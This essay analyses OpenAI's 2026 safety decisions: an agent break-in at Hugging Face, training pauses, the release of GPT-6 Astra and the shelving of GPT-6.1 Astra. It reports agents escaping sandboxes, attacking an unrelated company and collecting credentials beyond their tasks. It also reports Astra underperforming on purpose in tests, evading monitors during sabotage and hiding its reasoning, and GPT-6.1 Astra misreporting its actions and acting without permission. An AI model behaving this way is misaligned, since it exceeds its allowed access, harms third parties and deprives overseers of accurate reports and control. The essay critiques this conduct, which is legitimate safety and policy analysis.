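Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI's own security alert came on 19 July, eight days after the agents first ran code at Hugging Face, and the company connected the agents to the attack the next day.

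The agents had taken some private data, obtained credentials for Hugging Face's messaging platform and gained full control of one server. They had also broken into four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that by late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

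People fear much larger harms, such as an agent that shuts down a power grid or escapes its developer for good. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" about loss of control. The incident showed that agents can escape confinement, pool their work and attack a company unrelated to their task, but not that they would try to take power from people. The agents were pursuing a test score, and some refused to join in, although others began collecting access and credentials for the group beyond what their own tasks needed.

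### From August to December

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 August | OpenAI says it cannot rule out that Astra has reached the Critical level in cybersecurity |
| 18 August | It announces that it paused some training for two weeks and is still holding back its largest planned run |
| 28 August | It restarts that run |
| 1 September | It concludes that Astra has reached the Critical level |
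| 3 September | It releases GPT-6 Astra with restricted cyber functions |
| 20 September | It begins a second pause after a research model gets onto the internet |
| 28 September | It calls for safety cases before training continues, and news breaks that it has shelved GPT-6.1 Astra |
| 1 October | It resumes training |
| 23 October | It announces that it has resumed |

The Critical level comes from the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's plan for managing severe risks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that a model reaches that level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. In one test by experts, Astra built an attack that took over a computer when its browser opened a file. Astra had no part in the July break-in.

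The first pause was partial. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the pause covered reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release. Smaller-scale training and tests continued while the largest run remained on hold.

The second pause was broader and lasted 11 days. It covered reinforcement learning on OpenAI's frontier models and the company's internal use of them, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Before resuming, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems. Some escaped their sandboxes and reached the live internet, and OpenAI fixed the flaws they had used. It said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, but harder routes may have existed. The public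 did not learn that training had resumed until three weeks afterward, when it was too late to object.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, still gave GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model the company was holding back.

### Who answers, and to whom

The first premise clearly applies to the break-in. OpenAI built the agents, chose the test and decided which safeguards to leave off. In OpenAI's defense, the agents used flaws nobody knew about, and testers have to relax some safeguards to find out what a model can do. But OpenAI could have watched the agents without spoiling the test. It already had monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the text it produces as it works through a problem, but had not run them on this test. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. It also missed or failed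 to act on several warning signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. Intent affects blame, but a maker can owe compensation even if it meant no harm. Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew whose agents were responsible, and The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* said in July that it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint. OpenAI's summary of the incident does not mention compensation, so an outsider cannot tell whether OpenAI has paid for the damage.

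Critics disagree about whether payment would be enough. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi quotes Sean Heelan, who thinks a company should do this kind of training only if it can guarantee not to interfere with other businesses. thezvi would accept some interference if OpenAI could easily pay for the damage and did, but not if the damage could be unlimited. His distinction seems right, since money could make up for Hugging Face's losses but not for a permanent loss of control.

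Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's experiments, and most of the people whom the release of GPT-6 Astra exposed to danger had not agreed to the risk either. Customers accept OpenAI's terms, but an attack on a hospital's computers can harm a patient who has never heard of Astra.

A defender can point to a benefit for that patient in place of consent, because a model that finds flaws for attackers can also find them for the people who fix them. While OpenAI's agents were testing the company's defences during the second pause, they found a dangerous flaw in Brotli, a compression tool that popular web software uses. OpenAI reported it, and Brotli's developers released updated versions. Hansson's rule might permit this sort of exchange of risks. But OpenAI found the flaw by using its agents internally, so the patient could have had that benefit without Astra's release to the public.

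### A limit without a number

OpenAI did set a limit in advance. It adopted the current Critical threshold in April 2025, about 16 months before it said that Astra might have reached it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* makes a strong commitment, because it requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" a Critical model's risks during development as well, whether or not the company plans to release the model.

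But it is a limit on ability. A model that crosses it needs better safeguards, and the company need not stop building it unless those safeguards are inadequate. The framework also doesn't state how low the probability of harm must be for a risk to count as sufficiently minimized. OpenAI's leaders decide that, with advice from an internal group and oversight from a board committee. So when OpenAI announced that Astra's safeguards were sufficient, it was judging its own work by a standard that could mean Russell's one in a hundred million or Aaronson's 2%.

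Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was also rewriting the framework at the time. The changes OpenAI described in August made its rules stricter, which lessens the suspicion a company deserves when it changes its rules after seeing a worrying test result. For example, it began to monitor all use of Astra with tools, and it estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computation as the use being monitored.

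The timing is harder to defend. OpenAI could apply the rule about safeguards during development only once it suspected that Astra was Critical, and by then it had done at least some of the training with weaker isolation and less monitoring. To judge how dangerous that was, outsiders would need to know when Astra crossed the Critical threshold and what the model could reach on OpenAI's network at the time.

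Nobody outside the company had a veto. In late September Florida's attorney general asked a court to halt the development of ChatGPT until OpenAI had guardrails that a third party had approved. He argued in the filing that OpenAI had itself asked the government to restrain it. OpenAI answered that it was willing to work with states on industry-wide policies.

### Safer than the last model

OpenAI did not publish a probability that Astra would cause a catastrophe. It had just rated the model at the Critical level, so it could not argue that Astra was too weak to be dangerous. Its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he believed the company had reached artificial general intelligence, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI therefore had to show that Astra would not misuse its abilities, and that safeguards would prevent harm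 both by Astra itself and by any criminal who tried to use it.

Its main evidence came from tests comparing Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The last row of the table comes from OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Refused forbidden cyber requests from users trying to get round its safeguards | 59% | 91.5% |
| Tried to attack surrounding systems in a simulation of ExploitGym | 56% | 0% |
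| Flags for more serious misbehaviour in over 54,000 simulated coding tasks | not given | about half as many as Sol |

These are large improvements, and a defender can fairly say that OpenAI learned from July. But a limit on risk applies to how dangerous a model is, and a model can behave better than its predecessor and still exceed the limit. If Astra overstepped its instructions half as often as Sol but did four times as much damage each time, the expected damage would be twice as high.

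Repeated attempts could also get past the model's refusals. If each of 20 independent attempts had an 8.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed would be about 83%. OpenAI has further safeguards, including classifiers that look for misuse, so the real chance should be lower. *Path to Astra* does not give the number of runs for the simulated attacks. Even no attempts in 100 runs would be compatible with a true rate of about 3%.

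The flags are the hardest result to interpret. On the day of the release, OpenAI disclosed that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol, because it had more control over its chain of thought and was less likely to include incriminating information there. If monitors caught 90% of Sol's serious misbehaviour and only 45% of Astra's, Astra would receive half as many flags even if the two models misbehaved equally often. There is no evidence that the monitors missed this much, and they can also check a model's actions. But Astra could deliberately do badly in tests without being detected when OpenAI pushed it to, and it sometimes evaded the company's monitors while carrying out sabotage. Semafor's *Astra kicks off AI monitoring debate* (2026) reported the day after the release that safety experts were worried about how little of its thinking the model showed.

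OpenAI replies that Astra hid its behaviour mainly when told to, and that in ordinary tests it respected restrictions more often than Sol did. These results are evidence of how Astra tends to behave, but they are weaker evidence than they would be for a model that could not hide its behaviour.

In October, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, reported weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had since fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. It would help to know whether any of the weaknesses still existed when OpenAI released Astra on 3 September.

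OpenAI had a reasonable case for release despite the risk of intrusions like those in July, because it had restricted the dangerous functions, added monitoring, and could pay for damage on that scale. But it had not shown that the risk of a far greater harm was below any stated limit. Anyone who puts the burden of proof on the developer should conclude that the release failed step 4 for such harms. Critics of the release would have to show that Astra's risk exceeds a limit if the burden were theirs, and someone who takes that view can reply that nobody has done so.

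### A safety case before training continues

On 28 September OpenAI adopted a standard closer to the critics' own. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally the documentation would be a full safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star" because it does not yet know how to make one as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

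The guidelines include several precautions that could have helped in July. Developers should keep records that agents cannot alter, and run live monitoring that can automatically pause a dangerous run. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that they should also track whether models recognise tests, and block further work when this reaches set levels. thezvi adds that the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist would have to approve a run. He would like the board and ordinary technical staff to have a veto as well. OpenAI's list of approvers includes no one from outside the company.

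The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so they would not have required a safety case for releasing Astra. OpenAI had also restarted its largest run a month before publishing them. In OpenAI's defence, companies learn from experience, and by November it reported using safety cases and requiring a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use or from internal use to release. Outsiders could judge the new standard much better if OpenAI published any safety case it made for the training it resumed on 1 October.

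### The price of waiting

At the launch, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claimed that the model led the field in software engineering and science and had already helped solve long-standing problems in mathematics. A delay of a few months would have preserved most of these benefits. A mathematical proof, for example, would be equally valid if it came in December instead of September. People could have continued to use GPT-5.6 Sol in the meantime, so they would have missed only Astra's improvements over it.

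OpenAI has a better argument against delay when it comes to computer security. It expects many other models, including open-source ones, to reach similar abilities soon, so a delay would shorten defenders' head start. But OpenAI could have given Astra to selected defenders without releasing it to everyone else. The wider release may have added little danger, since the public version refuses advanced cyber work, but only if the refusals and monitors work as well as OpenAI hopes.

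Rivals played a smaller part in the decision than one might expect. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* provides for the case where another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI did not rely on this provision in *Path to Astra*, where it claimed that its own safeguards were sufficient. If those safeguards were insufficient, OpenAI can hardly use its rivals' conduct as an excuse later.

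OpenAI later complained about competition. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report from 1 December, says that OpenAI called its pause costly because it could not know whether other laboratories had comparable standards. Altman and Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards each time its models were about to cross a limit. They left open how anyone would enforce this.

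They suggested basing the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that laboratories can't easily compare their figures and that the measure misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders can't verify the figures OpenAI has published. Still, a company that says it can't stop alone ought to be proposing common rules, and this proposal is a start.

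The pauses also weaken the claim that competition makes restraint impossible. OpenAI halted some of its most important work twice and skipped a release within about three months. Anthropic delayed the pretraining of new frontier models by six weeks, which it said was unrelated to any security incident. thezvi suggested that Anthropic should also hold back its next top models until the end of the year unless a rival caught up. These delays are short, and a year-long halt would be much harder to survive. OpenAI could make its argument about competition easier to assess by disclosing what it lost by pausing.

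### Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, told the *Wall Street Journal* that GPT-6.1 Astra was worse than GPT-6 Astra in two respects: it was not always honest with users about what it had done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools even when that might be unsafe.

OpenAI had better grounds for shelving this model than for releasing the previous one, although it relied on its own tests both times. Failing a safety test is stronger evidence of danger than passing one is of safety, so someone who distrusts the tests can accept the shelving and still doubt the release. The shelving makes the previous model's passing result a little more credible, since it shows that the tests can detect a badly behaved model and that OpenAI will sometimes act on the results.

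OpenAI also gave up less by waiting this time, because customers had received GPT-6 Astra less than a month before. Altman told CNBC that the decision was part of the normal course of business, as the model would not have been good for users. This is a sensible reason, and a carmaker might drop a model for the same reason if customers complained about the steering, but it has nothing to do with a duty to strangers.

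A duty not to build would have required more. OpenAI kept the base model, the version before reinforcement learning, and hopes to train it further for future GPT-6 models, so it could still be stolen or cause harm during training. The model mainly responsible for the July break-in was one that OpenAI never intended to release.

OpenAI was stricter with that July model, whose weights it quarantined. On the public evidence, GPT-6.1 Astra did not need such treatment, since more training might correct its faults and nobody has shown that the base model is above any limit on risk. Shelving it may have been all that OpenAI had to do, but to judge that, outsiders would need to know who can still use the model and for what. If the model had been above the limit, OpenAI would have had to stop training it and lock away or delete its weights.

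OpenAI has accepted a duty of this stronger kind for one type of system. According to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*, it wrote that "we should not pursue" fully autonomous self-improving AI "unless and until it can be done safely", and that the decision must also depend on informed democratic choices. This commitment applies to the research itself, so OpenAI could not honour it just by keeping the finished system in-house. But AI already does some of the work in AI research, so OpenAI would have to say in advance how much more AI could do before the commitment applied.
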